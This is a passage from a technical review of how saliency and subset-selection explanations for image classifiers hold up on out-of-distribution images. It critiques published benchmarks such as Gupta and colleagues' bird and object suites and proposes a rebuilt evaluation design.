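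Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people notice. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs with the predicted breed and a map, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies) or Integrated Gradients.

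Participants gave a sound ResNet-50 median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of map when it labelled the ten breeds it had learned. When the same kind of model labelled breeds outside its list, they didn't recommend it, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the kinds of map. They relied mainly on the wrong labels. Most participants did say that the map missed the part they expected when a model had learned to use backgrounds, yet the median ratings were still 2, 2 and 3.

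Participants had studied a short guide to the ten breeds, so they could often spot a wrong label for themselves. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about. That case matters more for a bird classifier, because its users often can't name the bird. The study also compared kinds of map only with one another, so its results don't show whether any map was better than none.

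### Why a foreign picture can get an ordinary map

The map may not show that an image belongs to a class the model never learned, and the 2025 critique of OOD detection by Li and colleagues suggests why. They trained a ResNet-18 on only cats, aeroplanes and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, so the model's features for the two animals overlapped heavily. A detector that measured how far each image's features lay from those of the training classes got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

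Grad-CAM builds its maps from the same network's features. If a dog produces roughly the same features as a cat, the map for "cat" will probably mark the dog's head and body as it would a real cat's. The map would be faithful, and it would also look plausible to someone who can't identify the animal.

More capable networks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of images from learned and unseen classes, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5% short of perfect separation on a hard set of unseen classes.

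Uncertainty is not a dependable signal either. Li and colleagues tested OOD detectors that use scores computed from the logits of 14 ImageNet models. At a common threshold, where detectors accept 95% of in-distribution pictures, they also accepted over 60% of OOD pictures on average. The models were also unsure about ordinary ImageNet pictures that fit several labels. If a photograph shows both a cup and a keyboard, an uncertainty map might mark both objects, although the model learned both classes.

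A background class helps only if its training images resemble the images from unlearned classes that the network is later given. In one test, the learned classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the background class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. A map for the background class would fail on the same kinds of images.

### Concepts instead of pixels

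Some newer work explains foreign pictures with lists of concepts. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a paper from July 2026, use sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to rebuild another network's internal activity from a small number of active units, each of which ideally stands for one visual concept. The researchers trained one on each of several layers of two ImageNet classifiers. They then compared the picture's pattern of active units $z_l$ in layer l with the average pattern $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ for training pictures of the predicted class:

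$$s_l(x) = \cos\big(z_l,\; \mu_{\hat c,l}\big)$$

A low average over the layers marks the picture as OOD. This combines two of the possible targets, because it explains why the picture is unusual for the predicted class. For instance, if the classifier calls an unlearned species of finch a goldfinch, the unit for yellow plumage might be inactive.

On the ViT-B/16 classifier, the average AUROC for unseen classes was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best rival. Scores ranged from 0.986 on handwritten digits to 0.726 on SSB-Hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's. Li and colleagues' argument therefore holds best for similar classes, since a classifier trained on photographs of objects can often separate them from digits without having learned any digits.

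Karmacharya and colleagues tested the explanations by having GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, name each unit from the training pictures that activated it most. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the names of the most active units described each of 600 pictures: 200 in-distribution, 200 from unseen classes, and 200 from learned classes under a shift such as corruption. Agreement was higher on the in-distribution pictures than on either other group, and the gap was wider in later layers.

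Agreement with the judge measures plausibility, not faithfulness. If a unit named "spider web" responds to a lace curtain, the judge will count a disagreement, but the explanation may correctly report the cause of a mistake. Agreement also fell for altered pictures of learned classes, so low agreement doesn't show that a class is unseen. The choice of pictures probably widened the gap, because three of the eight unseen-class collections contain digits, small clothing pictures or chest X-rays, which few concepts learned from ImageNet fit. A test using only unseen classes similar to the learned ones would show more clearly whether the concepts help where detection is hard.

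### Learned classes among the unseen ones

All these results assume that the unseen classes really are unseen. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this by inspecting 400 random pictures from each of the collections that researchers commonly use as OOD data for ImageNet. The share that showed an ImageNet class, leaving out unclear pictures, was often large:

| Collection | Contamination |
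|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that the class itself overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". The rest is incidental, meaning that an object from an ImageNet class happens to appear in a picture of something else. For example, flying foxes are not an ImageNet class, but one photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background, and oranges are an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges, and the benchmark counted its high confidence as a detection error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was counted as correctly rejecting the picture.

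Contamination sets a minimum false-positive rate. On SSB-Hard, a detector that accepted 95% of learned objects and rejected all others would still have a rate of about 0.95 × 41.6%, or 40%. The sparse-autoencoder method had a rate of 83.8% there with ViT-B/16, so contamination may account for nearly half of that figure. Contamination may also affect an example from Li and colleagues, who report that models were as sure about the "striped" class in Textures as about learned classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that images in this class often show zebras, which ImageNet models have learned.

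Contamination also distorts explanation scores. Suppose insertion scores average 0.70 on learned objects and 0.40 on truly unseen ones. At the contamination rate of Places, the supposedly unseen collection would average 0.58, shrinking the gap from 0.30 to 0.12. A stronger network recognises more of the learned objects in the contaminated collection with high confidence, so contamination tends to raise its insertion score while worsening its detection score. A plausibility test would also wrongly penalise a map that marks the oranges in the flying fox picture, since "orange" is a correct answer for it.

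Bitterwolf and colleagues' remedy is NINCO, a collection of 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They inspected every picture themselves and removed any with a visible or doubtful ImageNet object. They excluded even the Sumatran orangutan, because the ImageNet class name includes the word "orangutan", although the class's scientific name refers to the Bornean species. They checked NINCO only against ImageNet's classes, so anyone pairing it with a classifier of 200 bird species would have to check it again against those species.

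### Traces of resizing

Images from a collection with no learned classes can still be identified by how their files were processed. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers who pair them with larger photographs have to shrink the photographs, and different methods leave different traces. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 0, 200, 0, 200, keeping the first pixel of each pair gives 0, 0, while averaging each pair gives 100, 100. Over a whole photograph, the first method tends to leave jagged edges and the second smooth ones.

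If only the OOD images have jagged edges, a detector can identify them without recognising what they show. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) released corrected versions of two resized collections for testing OOD detection, one from ImageNet and one from LSUN, a collection of scenes.

The same trace can distort explanation scores. Pixel-level gradient maps may respond to the jagged edges and become more speckled, which lowers measures of smoothness or similarity. Insertion starts from a blurred image without the jagged edges and restores them region by region, so the score partly reflects the classifier's response to those edges. ROAD fills removed pixels with an average of their neighbours, which would smooth away the edges along with the content. Pairing tiny CIFAR-100 pictures with full-size bird photographs creates the opposite trace, because enlarging the small pictures makes them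 blurry.

Researchers can avoid most of this by starting from originals of similar size and processing both collections with the same program and settings. If the sizes differ, they can shrink and enlarge the in-distribution pictures in the same way as the out-of-distribution ones. If the explanation scores also drop for these resized pictures, resizing is part of the cause.

### Unintended visual differences

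Collections can also differ in framing, lighting or style. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) limited such differences by taking their unseen classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come. They removed classes that contain or fall within a learned class, then hand-picked the remaining classes that people could tell apart from the learned ones. They excluded "viola", for example, because a viola looks too much like a violin, and "aqualung" because nearly all its pictures show scuba divers. The benchmark has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

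Yang and colleagues then compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which has stylised pictures of classes the model learned. Even when the two sets were equally far from ImageNet, as measured by a separate network's features, newer detectors flagged the unfamiliar style more readily than the unseen classes. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the prediction unchanged but lowered the image's rank on two detectors by 38.4% and 39.6%.

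Framing affects insertion scores too. Suppose a map ranks an object's regions first, and confidence rises in a straight line from zero to 0.80 as the object appears, then stays there. If the object covers a fraction f of the picture, the score is

$$0.80\,(1 - f/2)$$

An object covering a fifth of the picture gives 0.72, and one covering three fifths gives 0.56. A collection of close-ups would therefore seem to have worse explanations, even if confidence and map quality were the same. Matching the collections on object size would remove this effect.

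ImageNet-OOD has two drawbacks for this purpose. Yang and colleagues excluded every organism because the ImageNet hierarchy classifies living things inconsistently, so the collection can't test a bird classifier on birds it never learned. Also, many networks train on ImageNet-21K labels before their final training on ImageNet. For such a network, the 637 classes are missing only from the final list of answers, and the network's features may distinguish those classes well.

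The newest way to address both contamination and differences of source is to look for unseen classes inside ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues started with 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class. Two annotators examined each picture using image searches and model suggestions, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. Only 655 pictures showed an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes. Another 962 contained a learned class, and the annotators couldn't decide on the other 980.

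These 655 pictures went through the same collection process as the in-distribution ones, so a detector can't tell the two apart by source. They are also very hard to detect, and every combination of classifier and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had a false-positive rate of at least 51%. This is partly because each picture had already misled the people who first labelled it, so the set isn't typical of the out-of-distribution pictures a classifier would meet.

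The original wrong label is useful for testing explanations because it gives testers a class to explain, so they don't have to invent a rule for choosing one. For example, one picture of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, is labelled "electric ray". A tester could ask for the map of "electric ray" and check what evidence the network found for it. But ImageNet's training pictures probably contain similar mistakes, so a network may have learned from other mislabelled barbs that "electric ray" is the right answer.

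## A published benchmark examined and rebuilt

In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues published a benchmark that combined related, complement and transformed counterparts. They used it to test whether subset-selection explanations remain reliable on unfamiliar images, comparing existing methods with their own. They conclude that existing methods "degrade severely" on these images and that theirs significantly closes the gap. Their results suggest a modest improvement over the baseline on bird photographs, but don't show that the explanations became less faithful under the shifts, because several other things changed along with the images.

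### The two suites and the method

The benchmark has a bird suite and an object suite:

| | Familiar | Related | Complement | Transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | CUB | NABirds (the North American Birds dataset) | 50 non-animal classes of CIFAR-100 | CUB with noise and geometric changes |
| Objects | COCO | all of CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist | COCO with blur, rotation and other changes |

The baseline for birds has two stages. HSIC-Attribution first produces a map by measuring how strongly the classifier's output depends statistically on each part of the picture. SMDL, the greedy search from Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper, then ranks the regions by four scores. One of these, a confidence score, needs a separately trained network.

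Gupta and colleagues replace that confidence score with one that needs no extra training. They add random noise to the classifier's weights several times and measure how sensitive the output is to the activity in each layer. This gives a list $d_i$ of average gradient sizes for candidate i, with one number per layer. They then compute how far the list lies from those of the training pictures, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

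$$s_i = \sqrt{(d_i-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(d_i-\mu)}, \qquad \text{confidence}_i = 1 - \frac{s_i-\min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j}$$

The term λI keeps the calculation stable. The method is designed to disturb the network more on unfamiliar input, so it uses stronger noise for pictures whose features lie far from the centre of the training data. The search then favours regions on which the network stays steady.

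The second formula rescales the distances within each batch. If three candidates have distances of 2, 4 and 6, the middle one gets a confidence of 0.5. Adding a fourth candidate with a distance of 10 raises that confidence to 0.75. The objective therefore depends on the other candidates in the batch as well as the chosen regions. Gupta and colleagues cite the usual guarantee for greedy search, but it requires a fixed objective, and they don't prove that theirs meets the conditions.

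### The size of the gap

These are the results for birds when SLICO, a superpixel program, divides the pictures:

| | CUB | NABirds | CIFAR-100 | Altered CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, baseline | 0.7251 | 0.5232 | 0.3109 | 0.3682 |
| Insertion, new method | 0.7374 | 0.5558 | 0.3493 | 0.3801 |
| Deletion, baseline | 0.0272 | 0.0170 | 0.0256 | 0.0176 |
| Deletion, new method | 0.0266 | 0.0163 | 0.0256 | 0.0173 |

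The new method has higher insertion scores everywhere, including on CUB, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images barely narrows. Each gap below is the CUB insertion score minus the counterpart's insertion score. SEEDS is another superpixel program.

| Gap in insertion | NABirds | CIFAR-100 | Altered CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLICO, baseline | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.357 |
| SLICO, new method | 0.182 | 0.388 | 0.357 |
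| SEEDS, baseline | 0.216 | 0.343 | 0.345 |
| SEEDS, new method | 0.188 | 0.344 | 0.368 |

The gap shrinks most for NABirds with SEEDS, by 13%. On altered CUB, it stays the same with SLICO and widens with SEEDS. "Significantly closes" is too strong for these figures.

The way the program divides the picture matters more than the new confidence score. With a grid instead of SLICO, the baseline's insertion score was 0.1612 on altered CUB and 0.1299 on CIFAR-100. Switching to SLICO raised these scores by 0.207 and 0.181. Adding the new confidence score then raised them by only 0.012 and 0.038. Gupta and colleagues don't give the number of regions, which can also matter. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CUB with plain square patches, going from 49 patches to 196 lowered the insertion score from 0.6903 to 0.5805 but improved the deletion score from 0.1061 to 0.0853.

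Gupta and colleagues write that insertion and deletion scores drop by up to 40%. That matches the drop in the grid baseline's insertion score on NABirds, but the same baseline's score fell by 81% on CIFAR-100. Lower deletion scores are better, so a drop in that score is an improvement. The loss is not specific to subset selection, since HSIC-Attribution on its own scored about the same as the grid baseline on CUB and lower on all three counterparts.

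### Why the insertion scores fell

With SLICO, the baseline's insertion score got worse under every shift while its deletion score got better. Lower confidence alone would have this effect, as in the earlier example where every confidence halves. If the classifier's average confidence were 0.95 on CUB and 0.69 on NABirds, and every step of the curve shrank in proportion, the lower confidence would explain the whole drop in insertion score on NABirds. Gupta and colleagues don't report confidence on the full pictures, so readers can't check this from the paper.

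A single scaling factor would lower both scores by the same percentage. On NABirds, insertion fell by 28% and deletion by 38%, which is roughly compatible with one factor. On CIFAR-100, insertion fell by 57% and deletion by 6%, so something else must also have changed. Deletion scores this close to zero depend heavily on the classifier's confidence in the class when the picture is nearly blank. That confidence could differ between the classes it predicts for birds and for household objects.

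The choice of pictures may also have widened the gap. HSIC-Attribution's scores on CUB, 0.6843 for insertion and 0.0647 for deletion, are identical to those in Chen and colleagues' paper. Chen and colleagues computed theirs on 600 photographs, three per species, that a ResNet-101 had classified correctly. Gupta and colleagues don't give their sample sizes or name their bird classifier, but the match suggests that they either copied these scores or used the same photographs and network. CIFAR-100 pictures can't be filtered for correct classification, because a bird classifier has no correct label for objects such as sweet peppers.

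Such a filter can have a larger effect than any of the shifts. Chen and colleagues also tested 400 CUB photographs that the network had misclassified, explaining the true species instead of the predicted one. SMDL's insertion score was 0.1772 on these photographs, compared with 0.7262 on the correctly classified ones. This difference of 0.549 arose within a single collection, while the largest gap in Gupta and colleagues' SLICO results is 0.414.

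Gupta and colleagues also don't make clear which class the maps explain. They describe the scores as changes in the probability of the predicted class, but don't specify whether an altered photograph keeps the original's prediction or gets a new one. They show a map for a CIFAR-100 picture labelled "sweet pepper", which isn't a CUB class. The map could explain whichever bird species the classifier named, or they may have fine-tuned a classifier on CIFAR-100, but then the picture wouldn't be out-of-distribution.

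CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide. A network like Chen and colleagues' takes inputs 224 pixels wide, so each original pixel fills a 7 by 7 block. On a 10 by 10 grid, each patch would contain about ten original pixels. The change from birds to objects therefore comes with a severe loss of detail. Putting the CUB photographs through the same resizing would have shown how much of the drop came from resolution.

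### How many NABirds species are in CUB

As a counterpart to CUB, NABirds mixes classes that CUB shares with classes that it lacks. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that 348 of NABirds' 555 classes don't occur in CUB, and that 59 of CUB's 200 classes don't occur in NABirds. If Gupta and colleagues sampled the classes evenly, about 63% of their "related" photographs show birds the classifier never learned.

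The baseline's NABirds score of 0.5232 could then have different causes. Shared species and unlearned species might both average 0.52, or shared species might average 0.70, almost as high as on CUB, and unlearned species 0.42. In the second case, most of the drop would come from new species and hardly any from new photographers, cameras or locations.

Gupta and colleagues describe NABirds as having 555 species, whereas *PEEB* (2024) lists 400. The 555 are classes, and some species have several, such as one for adult males and another for females. Shi (2026), in *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?*, groups the 555 classes under 404 parent classes. A bird whose plumage is rare in CUB can be hard to recognise even if CUB includes its species, so plumage needs matching too.

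### The object suite

The second suite uses Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt and draws a box around each. The baseline is Visual Precision Search (VPS), which ranks regions by how well they allow the detector to recover a chosen box and category. The insertion score follows the overlap between the detected and target boxes multiplied by the detector's confidence. With SLICO regions, the results were:

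| | COCO | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist | Altered COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, VPS | 0.3512 | 0.0857 | 0.0954 | 0.0439 |
| Insertion, new method | 0.3729 | 0.1239 | 0.1028 | 0.0879 |
| Deletion, VPS | 0.0725 | 0.0276 | 0.0349 | 0.0300 |
| Deletion, new method | 0.1256 | 0.1054 | 0.0582 | 0.0258 |

A dataset's type depends on what the model learned, so CIFAR-100 is the related counterpart here, although it was the complement in the bird suite. The full CIFAR-100 isn't a clean related counterpart, because it includes classes that COCO also has, such as bicycles and buses, and others that COCO lacks, such as whales and tulips. iNaturalist isn't a clean complement either, since its many bird photographs fit COCO's class "bird". VPS has a lower insertion score on the related counterpart than on the complement, and the new method has a higher one. The small size of CIFAR-100 pictures could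 be hiding the effect of their content.

Whether COCO is in-distribution for this detector is also uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues don't name the version they used, and *Grounding DINO* (2023) describes several, some trained without COCO images. Adding COCO to the training data of one small version raised its average precision on COCO from 48.5 to 56.1. A complement is hard to define for any version, because the user specifies the classes in text.

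The target boxes are also a problem. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024), which introduced VPS, explains the annotated box and category of each object. CIFAR-100 has no annotated boxes, and Gupta and colleagues don't say what they used instead. Rotated COCO pictures need rotated boxes. With a detector confidence of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.8 between its box and the target, the product is 0.56. Leaving the target box unrotated might reduce the overlap to 0.5 and the product to 0.35, even if the detector and the map are as good as before.

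Even without a shift, the insertion score depends on whether the detector succeeds. In the VPS paper's tests on COCO, the score was 0.5459 for correctly detected objects, 0.3357 for misclassified ones and 0.2102 for missed ones. A counterpart on which the detector misses more objects will therefore tend to score lower, even if the maps are no worse.

The case for the new method is weaker here than in the bird suite. On CIFAR-100, it raises insertion by 0.038 but worsens deletion by 0.078. Gupta and colleagues name this trade-off as a problem for future work. They also write that insertion on CIFAR-100 more than doubles, but their scores show gains of 45% with SLICO and 90% with SEEDS. Insertion does double on altered COCO, where deletion also improves with SLICO.

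### The comparison that holds up

In the bird suite, both methods explain the same pictures, presumably with the same classifier. Low resolution, unlearned species and low confidence affect both, so they can't by themselves explain why one method scores higher. With SLICO and SEEDS, the new method beats the baseline on insertion in all eight comparisons. Its deletion score is better in six, equal in one and worse in one. This is reasonable evidence that the new method ranks regions slightly better by these two measures.

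How certain that is depends on the sample size. On altered CUB with SLICO, the gain in insertion is 0.0119. If the gain varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval would run from 0.004 to 0.020 with 600 photographs. With 100, it would run from −0.008 to 0.032 and include zero. Gupta and colleagues report no intervals.

The source of the gain is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that removing the original confidence score from SMDL lowered insertion on CUB by only 0.0093, so that score contributed little. Gupta and colleagues replaced it but didn't test the search without any confidence score. That test would show whether their uncertainty estimate helps or the search does better without the old score.

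### Rebuilding the bird suite: matching the species

The design that follows is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it. It keeps Gupta and colleagues' idea of testing several kinds of shift together, but makes each comparison change as little as possible:

| Compared with CUB test photographs of learned species | What changes |
|---|---|
| NABirds photographs of the same species | the source |
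| CUB photographs of species left out of training | whether the classifier learned the species |
| NABirds photographs of species left out of training | both |
| Altered copies of the same CUB photographs | one known operation |

The first step is to match the species. Names alone aren't enough, because "Cardinal" in CUB is "Northern Cardinal" in current checklists. When Shi matched CUB's 200 class names to a 2025 checklist, 163 agreed after simple clean-up, 18 needed approximate matching, 18 needed a hand-made list of aliases, and one needed a manual check. *Semantic Capability Acquisition* provides class lists that are a useful second source, but it warns that its original matching scripts are lost and that the lists may not be disjoint under current taxonomy. The builder should drop any species that is split in one collection but not the other, then publish the final list.

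Where males and females look different, the builder should also match plumage. According to Caltech, which hosts CUB, each CUB photograph has 312 yes-or-no attributes, including colours. The builder can use these to select NABirds photographs with a similar mix of plumages. Both collections also mark each bird with a box, so the builder can match how much of the frame the birds fill. One program should then resize the originals from both collections in the same way.

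The builder should check labels and duplicates before training. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes CUB++, a version of CUB with corrected labels and 252 fewer pictures, which is a better starting point than the original. Caltech warns that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, so ImageNet pretraining may have included some of CUB's test photographs. The builder should remove any test photograph with a near-duplicate in either training collection and report how many it removed.

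A second related source would help separate the effect of NABirds from the effect of any new source. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* also introduces iCub100, a set of 19,698 iNaturalist photographs of CUB's 200 species. If explanation scores fall on NABirds but not on iCub100, the cause is probably something particular to NABirds.

### Leaving species out of training

CUB shares 141 of its classes with NABirds. The builder can divide these into three groups of 47 and train three classifiers, each on the 153 CUB species outside one of the groups. Every shared species is then unlearned for one classifier and learned for the other two. When the results are averaged over the three classifiers, the learned and unlearned sets contain the same species, so a difference between them can't come from some species being easier than others. If taxonomic checks reduce the number of shared species, the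 same design works with smaller groups.

For unlearned species, the map explains the predicted class. The four combinations of source and training might give these insertion scores:

| | CUB | NABirds |
|---|---|---|
| Learned species | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Unlearned species | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In this invented example, moving from CUB to NABirds lowers the score by 0.05 for learned species and 0.10 for new ones. Moving from learned to new species lowers it by 0.22 on CUB and 0.27 on NABirds. The two changes together lower it by 0.32, which is 0.05 more than the sum of their separate effects. A single NABirds average would not separate these effects.

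A species left out of training is further from the training distribution if its close relatives are left out too. In Shi's classification, 87 of the 124 genera in CUB are represented by a single species. Leaving out one of those species removes its whole genus from training, whereas a left-out warbler may still have several close relatives in the training set. The builder should report the two cases separately.

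A test with objects instead of birds is optional. COCO photographs without birds would suit it better than CIFAR-100 images because they are large enough to resize in the same way as the bird photographs.

### Grading the alterations and carrying maps across

For the transformed counterpart, the builder applies noise, blur, compression and rotation separately, each at five strengths, and matches the strengths by loss of accuracy, as Tětková and Hansen did. Gupta and colleagues report a single average over noise and geometric changes and don't give the strengths.

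A superpixel program may divide a noisy copy differently from the original, which would change the regions as well as the picture. The builder should therefore divide the original once and apply the same boundaries to the altered copy, rotating them where necessary. A second run with new boundaries would show how much of the drop comes from the division.

To measure stability, the builder aligns the two maps before comparing them, again as Tětková and Hansen did. Using the original's map to rank the regions of the altered copy allows a further test. Let A be the insertion score on the original photograph and O the score on the altered copy with its own map. Let C be the score on the altered copy when the original's map, moved along with the picture, decides the order of the regions. The drop then has two parts:

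$$A - O = (A - C) + (C - O)$$

The first part is the drop that occurs even when the ranking stays the same. Lower confidence can cause this drop. The second part compares two rankings on the same altered picture. If A is 0.74, C is 0.40 and O is 0.38, then 0.34 of the drop occurs with an unchanged ranking and only 0.02 comes from the new ranking being worse. If C were 0.60 instead, the evidence against the explanation method would be much stronger, because the method would have missed a far better ranking.

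If C is lower than O, the new map suits the altered picture better than the old one did. This is expected when the classifier has switched to other evidence and the explanation reflects that change. The split still relies on masking, so the builder should repeat it with a less visible fill, such as ROAD's.

### What to record

For each picture, the builder should publish:

- the predicted class and the class that the map explains
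- the classifier's confidence in that class on the full picture and on the blank canvas
- the raw insertion and deletion scores
- the scores for random orderings of the same regions
- the scores for the best and worst orderings that a search can find

For altered copies, the builder should also report the share of pictures that keep their prediction at each alteration strength, and give scores for all pairs and for the retained pairs. Publishing each picture's scores lets other researchers apply a different filter or correction without repeating the search.

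A claim that a new method closes the gap between CUB and its out-of-distribution counterpart needs a confidence interval for the method's gain on the counterpart minus its gain on CUB. In Gupta and colleagues' results with SLICO, this difference is 0.020 for NABirds, 0.026 for CIFAR-100 and about zero for altered CUB. The interval should come from resampling whole species, since photographs of one species may all change in similar ways.

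Six photographs of each shared species would give 846 in total. If the change in score varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval is about ±0.01, or somewhat wider if scores for photographs of the same species change together. The amount of computation is manageable but not small. Ranking 25 regions requires 325 trials per picture, so testing each original and its 20 altered copies would take about 5.8 million trials for each method and network. Gupta and colleagues' method needs several noisy passes per trial.

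### Networks, methods and settings

The suite should include several networks, because the ranking of explanation methods can change between them. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested 11 methods on three networks. On medical images, SmoothGrad was among the best methods for ResNet-50 in some fields but came last overall for ViT-Base. Grad-CAM came first for ViT-Base, while a simple method that covers one patch at a time came first for CLIP, which has the same basic architecture as ViT-Base but was trained differently. They scored only correctly classified images, so the rankings might differ on misclassified ones, which are common under a distribution shift.

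A convolutional network, a transformer trained on labelled pictures and a transformer with CLIP's starting weights would cover the main differences. The builder should report each network separately and be cautious about calling anything "unlearned" for CLIP, because it was pretrained on web-scale data. The size of an improvement can also vary between networks. On misclassified CUB photographs, Chen and colleagues' search raised HSIC-Attribution's insertion score by 5.2% with VGG-19 and by 17.6% with MobileNetV2.

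The methods should include Grad-CAM, HSIC-Attribution, the original SMDL search, the same search without a confidence score, and Gupta and colleagues' version. All the searches should use the same regions. Gupta and colleagues' method has settings for the strength of the noise, its response to unfamiliar pictures, and the weights of the four scores. The builder should choose these settings on CUB validation photographs and fix them before computing any score on a counterpart, because tuning on the counterparts would make the method look more robust than it is.
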